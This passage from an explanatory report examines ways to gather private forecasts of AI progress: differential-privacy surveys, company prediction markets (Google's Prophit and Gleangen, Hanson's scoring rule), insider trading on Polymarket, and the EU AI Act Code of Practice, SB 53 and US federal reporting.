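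Adding noise would fix this, but smaller groups need more noise. The table gives the typical error each method adds, in percentage points. Epsilon is 1.1 for the two-coin method and 1 for the others.

| Participants | Two coins, for a yes-or-no question | Each participant adds noise to their own probability | Trusted collector adds noise to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 82 | 47 |
| 5 | 39 | 63 | 28 |
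| 20 | 19 | 32 | 7 |
| 100 | 9 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 |

With five companies, even the best method adds an error of 28 points, so a true mean of 50% could easily come out as 25% or 75%. A higher epsilon would reduce the noise, but at an epsilon of 5 the error would still be about 6 points, and the guarantee would allow probabilities to differ by a factor of about 150. If the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, pools companies' forecasts as planned, it will have to choose between a figure that exposes its sources and one too vague to use.

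Individual employees are a more promising group to protect, because there are more of them. If 1,000 technical staff at several companies each sent a masked probability, the organiser could publish a mean accurate to a fraction of a point, and neither the employers nor the organiser would see any individual answer. But most of the 1,000 would know little about the latest training run. If the twenty who had worked on it all raised their forecasts by 40 points, the published mean would rise by less than one point. Asking only those twenty would bring the noise back up to 7 points, and their colleagues would know who the respondents were.

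## Prediction markets closed to the public

An engineer who sees a surprising test result can trade on it in a prediction market the same day, whereas a survey collects opinions only when the organiser sends it out. Traders can also stake more on the questions they know most about. The market price combines all the trades into one probability, much as a survey's mean combines answers. If a company opens the market only to its own staff, they can draw on secret results, as they can in a staff survey.

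The economist Robin Hanson built what was probably the first company prediction market in 1990, for 18 people at a software startup called Project Xanadu. They bet on questions such as whether anyone would develop cold fusion by 1991. Dan Schwarz, who ran one of Google's two markets, recounts this history in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Many large companies have tried a market since, and US intelligence agencies have run one for their own staff.

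### Hanson's rule

In a market of forty engineers, someone who wants to buy may find nobody who wants to sell. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, at a price that depends on the trades so far. Most such markets use a version called the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) developed further in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

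The program sells "yes" and "no" shares. A share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. The program tracks how many of each it has sold, q_yes and q_no, and calculates a cost:

C = b × ln(e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

The sponsor chooses b in advance. A question with more than two outcomes has one term in the sum for each. Traders pay the difference between C after their trade and C before it. The price of the next sliver of a "yes" share is

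price = e^(q_yes/b) / (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b))

The "yes" and "no" prices always add up to $1, so a price of 62 cents serves as a probability of 62%.

Suppose an AI company opens a market on whether a training run will finish by the end of June, and sets b at 100. Before anyone trades, C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 50%. Ana buys 50 "yes" shares, which raises C to 97.4. She pays the difference, about $28, or 56 cents a share, and the price rises to 62.2%. Ben thinks the chance is 45%, so he buys "no" shares until the price falls to that. Cleo thinks it is 80%, so she buys "yes" shares until the price rises to that.

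| Trader | Buys | Pays | Price of "yes" afterwards | Gain if the run finishes in time | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 "yes" | $28.1 | 62.2% | $21.9 | −$28.1 |
| Ben | 70.1 "no" | $32.4 | 45% | −$32.4 | $37.6 |
| Cleo | 158.7 "yes" | $101.2 | 80% | $57.5 | −$101.2 |

If the run finishes in time, the three together gain $47 from the company. If it doesn't, they lose $91.6 to it. In either case, the company's gain or loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade in between. The company loses most if traders push the price from 50% to almost 100% and turn out to be right. That loss cannot exceed 100 × ln 2, or $69.3, so the company knows its maximum loss before the market opens.

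The rule also rewards honesty. If the event happens, a trader who moved the price from p to r gains b × ln(r/p), so the program pays people who improve on the previous forecast and charges those who make it worse. Suppose Ana believes the chance is 62.2%. Buying 50 shares gives her an expected profit of about $3. If she bought 100 and pushed the price to 73%, her expected profit would fall to about 20 cents. She does best by stopping when the price matches her belief, just as a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting honestly.

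An expected profit of $3 won't motivate many engineers to trade. Increasing b to 10,000 would raise Ana's expected profit to about $300, but the company could then lose up to $6,931 on a single question.

### What a visible price gives away

Anyone who can see the price before and after a trade can work out the trade's size. The number of shares is b times the change in ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the price. If b is 100 and the price falls from 62.2% to 45%, the logarithm falls from 0.5 to −0.2, which means someone bet 70 shares against the deadline. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, point out that anyone who sees every price can reconstruct the exact sequence of past trades this way.

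The price doesn't show who traded, but a company can often narrow down the trader from little more than the time of the trade. If the price fell ten minutes after six people met about the training run, the manager has six suspects and knows how strongly one of them doubts the schedule. The market's operator usually has the traders' names, so a company market, like LEAP, is at best confidential, not anonymous.

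Cummings and colleagues worried that employees would not bet against their own team for fear of insulting coworkers or angering managers, which would make prices too optimistic. They set out to give traders plausible deniability by using differential privacy to add random noise to the market.

### Adding noise to the price

In the noisy market that Cummings and colleagues analysed, the program keeps the true number of shares secret and calculates prices from a number that it has randomly raised or lowered. This hides small trades, but it also lets traders profit from the noise. Suppose the true price in the example is 62.2% and the noise lowers it to 57.4%. Someone who knows only that 62.2% is about right can buy 20 shares for $11.97 that are worth $12.45 on average. The gain is only 48 cents, but the trader has contributed no information and can do it again, at the sponsor's expense, whenever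 the noise moves the price.

Cummings and colleagues proved that if the sponsor's expected loss is limited, the privacy guarantee must weaken as trades accumulate. The factor e^ε has to grow faster than linearly with the number of trades. The proof assumes that the noise does not depend on the trade it is hiding, though they thought the result probably holds without that assumption.

They did find a private design that works if everyone bets once, at the same time. Each person submits a probability and a stake. Once the outcome is known, the operator scores each person as one minus the squared error of their forecast, and pays them their stake multiplied by the difference between their score and the average. Suppose the three colleagues from the earlier example, who forecast 90%, 60% and 30%, each stake $10 and the event happens. Their scores are 0.99, 0.84 and 0.51, with an average of 0.78,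 so the first two gain $2.10 and $0.60 and the third loses $2.70. But if the first and third compare their results, they can calculate the second one's forecast.

To prevent this, the operator replaces each score in the average with a random number whose average is the true score, and shrinks everyone's expected profit. At an epsilon of 1, expected profits are 63% of what they would otherwise be. Colleagues who collude can no longer be sure of anyone's forecast. However, the operator still sees every forecast, the stakes aren't private, and the payments add up to zero only on average. With three people, the noise would also make the colleague who said 90% lose money about one time in four, despite having the best forecast. The noise matters less as more people take part.

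Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, avoided the impossibility result for continuous trading by charging a small fee for each trade. Traders pay it before the program draws the next noise, so on average the fee covers whatever they can gain by betting against that noise. Somebody with real information can still profit if their belief is far enough from the price. With the fee alone, the sponsor's maximum loss still grows slowly with the number of traders. To stop this growth, Frongillo and Waggoner run the market in stages, each four times as large as the one before. If a stage fills up, its fees pay for the next stage's losses.

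These markets look unpromising for a small group of insiders. With an epsilon of 1, published prices that stay within 5 points of the true ones with 95% probability, and at most 1,000 trades of one share each, the formula behind the single-stage version gives a b of about 3,000 and a maximum loss of about $2,100. If all thousand traders bought "yes", the price would rise only from 50% to about 58%. Twenty insiders who all knew the answer would move it by less than a fifth of a point. The version in stages has no limit on the number of traders, but for the same targets it guarantees only that losses will stay below about $90,000. Actual losses might be much smaller, since both figures come from worst-case proofs. The privacy guarantee covers one trade, so an insider who buys a hundred shares one at a time gets far less protection.

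*The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (2026) extends the argument to private cryptocurrency exchanges, where the market maker sees a blurred version of the orders but has to settle the real ones. The paper proves that a market maker who prices as accurately as the blurred information allows cannot also break even on the real orders. Either a sponsor has to pay for the privacy through subsidies, or the traders have to pay for it through fees.

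### Hiding the price itself

If the price exposes the trades, the sponsor can keep the price secret. *Opportunity Markets* (White and Liston 2025), published in August by the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, proposes markets in which only the sponsor sees the price at first.

In one example, a record label wants to hear about promising musicians before its rivals do. The label opens markets on questions such as "Will we sign Artist X in 2025?" and puts up as much as $25,000 on each. Fans who have spotted a promising artist buy "yes" shares. Only the label can see the price rise, which prompts it to investigate the artist. Traders don't learn whether their orders went through until a window of perhaps two weeks has passed, because otherwise they could work out the price by placing small trades. If the label signs the artist, the shares pay out, and the label has in effect paid the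 fans up to $25,000 for scouting.

White and Liston suggest that the label might start selling shares at about 1% and stop at about 30%. Under Hanson's rule, a scout who moved the price from 1% to 10% would pay about $700 for shares worth about $17,600 if the label signed the artist. In an ordinary market, the scout could win that much only if somebody bet against an unknown singer. Here the label deliberately takes the other side, as the sponsor does in any subsidised market, but the information doesn't reach competitors.

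An AI company could use the same design to learn which research ideas its staff believe in, and a ministry could use it to ask about AI progress without moving stock prices. But traders who can't see the price can't learn from it. Cleo, who believes the chance is 80%, would not know whether the price was 45% or 95%, so she would have to guess whether "yes" shares were underpriced. The price would combine traders' separate opinions, but traders couldn't revise their views in light of each other's, and such revision is part of what makes markets accurate.

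Traders also have to trust the sponsor. A label that knows both the price and its own plans could hint that it was about to sign someone while selling shares to the scouts who believed it. White and Liston admit that it is hard to design a market that prevents this, and rely mainly on reputation. They suggest that sponsors promise never to sell into their own markets, and publish all trades afterwards.

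Encryption doesn't remove the need for trust either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of private trading systems, describes CryptSec, an exchange where traders post encrypted orders and the operator proves to everyone that it matched them by the published rules. The operator still decrypts every order, so an employer that ran such a market for its staff would know what each of them had bet. The public can't see prices or quantities, but it can see when each order arrived, whether it was to buy or sell, and how the orders rank by price.

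### Google's two markets

Google has run the two largest company prediction markets, and staff could see the prices in both. One of them, Prophit, opened in April 2005, and about 20% of employees placed a bet over the next three years. Its markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals, such as the number of Gmail users. About a third of the markets were for fun, including one on the quality of a Star Wars film. Google gave out $10,000 in prizes each quarter and displayed the market prices on its internal home page.

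Schwarz describes a senior post that Google had failed to fill for six quarters in a row. Traders put the chance of filling it on time very low. An executive joked at a company meeting about being outraged by the "lack of brown-nosing", and the executives then made some hard decisions and completed the hire on time. The forecast was useful because it prompted the executives to prevent the delay it predicted, but scoring it only against the outcome would have counted against the traders.

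Bo Cowgill, who started Prophit, analysed its first two and a half years and found that the prices were well calibrated and improved over time. But he also found that traders overestimated the chances of good outcomes for Google, and that people who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar bets. Schwarz later found both patterns in Google's second market.

Both flaws would matter at an AI company. Staff who are too optimistic about their own company would overestimate how fast its models will improve and how easily its safety problems will be solved, so the market would overstate progress and understate danger. Correlated bets reduce the number of independent opinions behind the price. If forty engineers sit in five groups, and the members of each group think alike, their combined price may be little better than the average of five opinions.

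Prophit's founders built it to become a public product, but US gambling laws prevented this. They lobbied the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, to oversee such markets. Political support for looser rules disappeared after the 2008 financial crisis, and Google closed Prophit in 2011. Cowgill later regretted that the team had treated the internal market as a step toward a public one.

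Schwarz launched its successor, Gleangen, in April 2020, a month after Google sent its staff home because of the pandemic. By late 2022, 15,000 people had placed a bet, about 8% of employees, and more than 1,000 traded each month. They bet play money, and the best traders won real prizes. Traders several times gave high probabilities to pandemic policies long before Google adopted them.

In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest on large language models, with a prize budget and help from the leaders of Google's main research teams in the field. Participants forecast, for example, whether Google would integrate such models into Gmail by spring 2023 and how many parameters its next model would have. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's executives were alarmed, but most of the staff who worked on language models were much less surprised. People inside the company had the relevant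 knowledge, but nobody had asked them for it. Schwarz concluded that the contest should have included questions about Microsoft's products and OpenAI's next model.

Company prediction markets are easier to run on questions about rivals, because no manager's project is at stake and the answers usually become public. But an employee's privileged knowledge is mostly about their own company, which makes it harder to learn about AI progress from these markets.

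### Managers who did not want to know

Between his stints at Google proper, Schwarz worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company Google created. He built a prototype market in which engineers predicted how their projects would affect safety measurements. Different parts of the company defined these measurements differently and did not always share them. One vice-president agreed the forecasts would help divisions communicate, but said this ran against the division's goal of restricting such information. No manager backed the project.

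Waymo became more secretive after it accused a former engineer of selling its secrets to Uber. AI companies have similar worries, and many of them limit what one team may know about another's work. A market price combines everyone's knowledge, so everyone who sees it can learn what the training team knows. A company could admit only people who already have access, but then the market would have only twenty traders.

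Managers at Google were reluctant for other reasons. Schwarz offered Gleangen to the teams that forecast how many computers and how much land and power the data centres would need, where an error could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that it would improve accuracy. But they were responsible for a process that hundreds of people used, and their bosses judged them on whether the forecasts were transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems, so they had little to gain from more accurate forecasts.

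Anthropic also has an internal market. Keri Warr, an engineer there, announced it at a forecasting conference in the summer of 2024 and said it had a "focus on decision-makers", the group Prophit had neglected. Employees bet play money on things like when a team will finish a project, according to Kubinec in *Prediction markets*. There seems to be no public record of its accuracy.

A closed prediction market could in principle replace some of the surveys Anthropic has used to judge its models, and traders could update the price every day. But Anthropic would have to decide the outcome itself, as it does for its risk thresholds, so traders who expected a cautious verdict would bet on that verdict rather than on their own view of the model.

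### How accurate the prices were

Economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) made the best-known comparison, using markets at three firms, including Google and Ford. Their main result, which Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland quote in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, is that the markets' forecasts had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the firms' experts. That was the largest reduction, not the average, and because the measure squares the errors, it corresponds to a typical error about 13% smaller.

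In smaller trials, a market at Hewlett-Packard predicted printer sales better than the company's own process did, and traders at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the planning tools still showed it could be met. The traders used real money, part of which the companies provided. These markets had only 20 to 60 traders, so a market among a few dozen AI insiders might work.

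In a 2021 review for a lending company that was considering a market, Yagudin and colleagues still advised against starting one. Most companies had dropped their markets after a trial. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when the company's collaboration with university researchers did, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates left. The reviewers thought that academics had overstated the benefits, and that the markets had beaten forecasting methods that were by then twenty years old. They suspected that good software was lacking, that useful questions were hard to write, and that markets embarrass people by removing their excuses.

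A footnote in their review cites a survey of laboratory experiments that found markets much better at absorbing public information than private information. This is the most worrying item in the review for AI insiders, because an AI company would set up a market mainly to collect private information.

### Insiders who bet in public

Employees who want to trade on what they know can find a public market without their employer's permission. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest public prediction markets, offer contracts on model releases and other AI news. The Information reported that traders bet nearly $10 million on OpenAI's latest model in one week of December 2025.

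That week, a few accounts on Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The pattern proves little, though it looked suspicious. Kubinec doubted that anyone with access to OpenAI would risk losing it for a few thousand dollars.

At least one person apparently took such a risk. In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee who, according to a senior executive's message to staff, had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not name the employee or the trades, so outsiders cannot tell whether the case involved GPT-5.2. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*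 reports 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, which suggests that the employee was not alone.

In the largest known case at a company, federal prosecutors in New York charged Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026. They allege that Spagnuolo used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" and then traded on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says the account risked about $2.75 million in seven weeks of late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's annual ranking of popular searches, so the alleged secret was trivial and unrelated to AI. The Commodity Exchange Act charge carries the shortest maximum sentence, which is ten years in prison.

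In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that the bets were just gambling (Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reproduces part of WIRED's account). Prosecutors have not proved any of the allegations.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to measure how common such trading is by comparing the complete record of Polymarket trades, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion, with what luck would produce. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises their finding that 3.14% of accounts accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome, and that 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, may have traded on non-public information. A statistical test can't distinguish an insider from somebody who is very good at guessing, so some of those 1,950 accounts may belong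 to skilled forecasters.

The same paper reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something will happen by a given date. Most public questions about AI models take this form. Insiders have an advantage on these questions because they may know a launch date that others have to estimate.

### Better prices or rewarded leaks

Some supporters of prediction markets think insider trading is the point of them, because the people who know most have a reason to move the price towards the truth, and everyone else can see it for free. Gizmodo notes that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information on the grounds that they add "signal". On this view, banning insiders would leave less informed people to set the price. Kubinec saw signs of that in December 2025, when Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance and OpenAI a 29% chance of being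 bought by the end of 2026, although few buyers could have afforded either.

The argument is strong for important questions that insiders would otherwise keep quiet about, but the known AI cases are weaker support for it. Whoever bet on GPT-5.2 gave the public, at best, a few days' notice of a product launch. A contract on whether AI will automate research by 2030 would be far more useful to a government, but it would tie up an insider's money for years before paying anything. In December 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing artificial general intelligence in 2026, but people can't tell from such a price whether any insider contributed to it.

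Insider trading benefits people who read the price but harms the people on the other side of the bet. Spagnuolo's alleged profit came from traders who didn't know that their opponent had seen the answer. Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, quotes the authorities making this point. If outsiders expect to lose to insiders, they will stop trading, and insiders will have nobody to trade with. A subsidised market avoids this problem because the sponsor has agreed to lose money to people who know more.

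Insider trading on public markets also harms the employer. Rivals can see the prices, and although a launch date may be worth little to them, they could learn a great deal from a contract on a training run. Employees can also profit by passing secrets to friends or by influencing the result. For example, an engineer who has bet that a model will miss its deadline has a reason to delay it.

Closed markets keep most of the benefit and reduce these temptations. In the example with b at 100, staff who know the answer for certain can together take at most $69.3 from the company. If the market uses play money, they win a prize and some prestige. The people who run the company can learn from the price, but the public and the government, who may need forecasts of AI progress more, can't see it.

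### What US law forbids

US commodities law makes it an offence to trade on private information in breach of a duty to its owner, or after obtaining it by deception. A grain company may still buy and sell futures while knowing more than anyone else about its own harvest. Prosecutors therefore accuse Spagnuolo of misappropriating information from Google, and stress that Spagnuolo had certified understanding its confidentiality policies. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said that "corporate insiders cannot use confidential business information to turn a profit".

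Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that event contracts on a CFTC-regulated exchange fall under the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations. A further rule, nicknamed the Eddie Murphy Rule, bans government employees from trading on confidential government information. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* says that the CFTC first used this rule in April 2026, against Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant. Van Dyke had helped to plan the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and allegedly made $409,881 from thirteen Polymarket trades linked to it. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls his indictment the first federal one for insider trading on a prediction market.

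The courts have not yet settled how far these laws reach. Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, reports that a judge was still weighing in October whether Van Dyke's bet counted as insider trading. As of 7 December, the trial was about to open, and Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the court had left for trial whether the contracts are "swaps", a kind of derivative that the CFTC oversees. If they are not, the commodities charges in both cases would probably be harder to sustain. Wire fraud, which Spagnuolo also faces, doesn't obviously depend on the answer.

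*ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a way to detect informed trading, says that the old prohibitions fit decentralised markets such as Polymarket awkwardly. Haque (2026), in *Don't mention the rules*, reports the view that the CFTC must redefine insider trading before it can police the new venues. Meanwhile, exchanges enforce their own rules. Kalshi suspended an editor who worked for the YouTube creator MrBeast over about $4,000 of trades on markets related to him, and reported the case to federal regulators (GBH (2026)).

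*CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) describes the CFTC's final rule on event contracts, which takes effect on 29 January 2027. The rule brings these contracts under the reporting system for futures and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, so traders will have less privacy from the authorities. An AI insider who hopes to forecast anonymously by trading on a regulated exchange will then leave a record there.

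Employers' policies vary. Intelligize reports that Smith & Wesson forbids its staff to take any position connected with the company, while OpenAI forbids only trades that use inside knowledge. The law applies to both private and listed companies. Anthropic was considering strict controls on how staff sell its shares after it goes public, but Intelligize points out that these would not stop an employee from trading Kalshi contracts on when a model will be released.

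A company's own play-money market avoids most of these problems, since staff use the company's information with its consent and for its benefit. If a nonprofit instead offered engineers at several AI companies real money for accurate bets on their employers' next models, it would be paying them to use their employers' secrets. Showing the price only to the nonprofit would keep those secrets from the public, but the engineers would still breach their duties, and the nonprofit might also be liable.

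## Forecasts and briefings that only governments receive

An engineer who sells a forecast of the next model breaches a duty to the employer, but the employer owns the secrets and is free to share them with a government. AI companies now do this under European and Californian law and through agreements with US agencies. They provide forecasts about future models and test results for existing ones, often in the same document. Officials can repeat a test, but they can only wait to see whether a forecast comes true.

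### The date that Brussels asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk". A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which asks for forecasts. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways and need not give anyone a forecast date.

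The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, each company must define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of danger with safeguards attached. The company chooses the tiers, but they must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Every company must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

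Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the company estimates, for each risk, when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. On a plain reading, the estimate is for when the model will exist inside the company, which may be months before customers can use it.

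METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, has blanks for a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile. A company that entered 4, 10 and 30 months for cyberattacks would be giving a 10% chance of crossing into the next tier within four months, a 50% chance within ten and a 90% chance within thirty. An official responsible for defending hospitals would probably care most about the first figure, because it shows how little time there might be.

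Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. A newcomer then has four weeks to confirm its framework. The AI Office could therefore receive a newcomer's first forecast dates about seven weeks after the company learns it will pass the threshold, possibly while the model is still training.

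Revised dates may reach the AI Office more slowly. Companies must keep their frameworks current, but they have to do a full reassessment only every twelve months unless they have grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. If engineers privately cut an estimate from eighteen months to six, the company has some discretion over when to tell the AI Office.

Companies send a second document, the Model Report, by the time they release a model. Most of it is test results. The company has to describe how it ran each relevant evaluation, give all the scores, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The report must also contain a short forecast of the techniques and assets the company intends to use over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. For its most capable models, a company updates the report at least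 every six months, unless nothing has changed or a stronger model is less than a month away.

Companies can delay or withhold some of this information. With the AI Office's agreement, a company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version explaining why the risk is acceptable. The interim version can leave out the test results and the six-month outlook. Companies may also redact Model Reports where their own country's national security laws require it. That exception doesn't apply to frameworks, so the AI Office should still receive the dates even if some test results are redacted.

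Article 78 of the AI Act protects all this material. The Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act must guard trade secrets, request only what is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. They may still issue warnings, and may share confidential material with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. The Code adds that officials should treat information about future developments as "subject to change". This protects a company whose honest forecast turns out wrong, but it also reduces the consequences of submitting a careless or slanted one.

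The public sees much less than governments do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's European framework and also its framework under California's SB 53. It sets out risk tiers but gives no dates for reaching them.

OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the framework needs, and material changes go to a board committee and to the directors of the Irish subsidiary responsible for its models in the EU. A forecast date that has gone through this process is the company's official position, and the engineers who trained the latest model might give a different date in an anonymous survey.

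### Every company draws its own ladder

The estimates are hard to compare because each company defines its own tiers. In METR's template, a model reaches one cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. OpenAI's highest cyber tier is for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal. Two companies using these definitions could both forecast "twelve months" for very different capabilities.

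The same problem arises with automated research. In METR's template, a model reaches the automated-research tier if it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. OpenAI puts self-improvement under loss of control, where its second tier describes a model that roughly matches an expert's impact on complex, sustained tasks and can also reliably evade detection. Under a literal reading, a model that did an expert's work but was easy to monitor would not qualify. The date OpenAI forecasts for that tier could therefore be much later than the date it forecasts for automating its own researchers.

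OpenAI's public document defines no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. Without defined tiers, it can't estimate when it will reach a next tier.

A distant top tier is a subtler problem. The Code requires "appropriate" tiers, which gives companies wide discretion. If a company sets its next tier at a model that can run an entire weapons programme alone, a forecast of "more than five years" may be honest but of little use, because the company's models could improve enormously without prompting a new forecast.

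The question also changes whenever a company passes a tier. Suppose in January a company expects to pass its second tier in nine months. It does so in October and then forecasts 24 months to the third. An official who compared only the two numbers would conclude that progress had slowed, although the first forecast was right and the second concerns a much harder target.

### The plan to pool the estimates

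The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. In March 2026 the taskforce discussed asking companies the same questions twice a year and publishing or sharing only an anonymised industry figure. The Code already allows companies to draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys made with other companies when they estimate their own dates.

Asking every company the same questions would solve most of the problems with the tiers. If each company forecast when it would have a model that passes METR's eight-hour hacking threshold, their answers would refer to the same ability, and the AI Office could combine and score them. Five companies answering four such questions twice a year would produce forty forecasts annually, which is enough to show whether companies tend to be early or late. The forecasts would not be independent, however, since one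 breakthrough could make most of them wrong at once.

An industry figure could still reveal what one company thinks, especially if it is published repeatedly. Suppose five companies expect to cross the threshold in 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months, and the AI Office publishes the mean, 18. Six months later, the company that said 24 has finished a big training run and now says 3, while the others repeat their old answers. The mean falls to 13.8. Anyone who suspects that only one company changed its forecast can multiply the fall of 4.2 by five to get the size of the revision, 21 months. The median would fall from 18 to 12, which reveals less. As the cryptographic examples showed, adding enough random noise to hide the revision would make the figure too vague to use.

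The scheme would also be confidential, not anonymous, since the AI Office would still know which company gave which answer.

Companies might change their behaviour after seeing the figure. One that expected to automate its research in two years might hurry if it learned that the industry's median was eight months. Another might move its next forecast toward the median to avoid awkward questions, as members of a Delphi panel sometimes do. Sharing the figure could also raise problems under EU competition law, which restricts rivals from exchanging sensitive information about their future plans. Properly aggregated data is much less of a concern, but aggregation offers less protection when there are so few companies that they can work out one another's answers.

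The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the taskforce's meeting on 17 July and does not mention forecasts. At the meeting, the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider going further with its own models if a competitor has deployed one that may be unsafe. It told companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. The clauses give companies a reason to exaggerate how fast their rivals are moving, so the pooling scheme would do better to ask each company only about its own models.

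The AI Office also needs staff to read the forecasts. When the Code came out, the chairs who had drafted the safety chapter warned that the Office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow the frontier of AI development. They called for a foresight unit with strong technical staff, and for an AI safety unit of 100 people. By November 2026 the Office was at least presenting surveys of recent developments to its advisory bodies, including one on the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It's unclear whether the surveys drew on the companies' own dates.

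### California's summaries and a federal survey that never started

SB 53 requires large AI developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

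Internal use is a sensible focus, because Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the public learned much about it. But these summaries cover the dangers of models that a company already has. A company could tell the office that its current model poses little risk without disclosing that it expects the next one, due in four months, to be far more dangerous. The EU's question about the next tier covers that expectation.

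California's law also handles aggregation differently. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents, which are events that have already happened. The law does not require a similar report on the risk summaries. Incidents are easier to combine because several companies may each report a few, while a combined summary of four or five companies' opinions would raise the problems the EU taskforce faces.

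The US government came close to collecting companies' plans in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have reported every quarter whether they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. They would also have reported very large computing clusters. A cluster at the proposed threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed.

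Any company that answered yes would have received further questions about its planned training, security and safety tests, and about who held the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned). The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industry. The law makes it a crime to refuse to answer, or for officials to disclose the answers without authorisation.

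The proposal asked for plans, which are easier to check than forecasts. A company that says it will start a run of 10^26 operations in March must already have reserved the chips, and the chip suppliers and the electricity company know about it. But a plan doesn't show what the company expects the model to be able to do. Two companies could report identical runs even if one expected a slightly better chatbot and the other a replacement for its researchers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the rule never took effect.

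### Testing and briefings in Washington

Since then the US has relied mainly on testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release. Its predecessor signed the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and CAISI made new agreements with companies in May 2026. An executive order followed in June. In August officials discussed an evaluation framework with companies but have not published it, so outsiders can't tell which tests a model will face or what score would worry the government.

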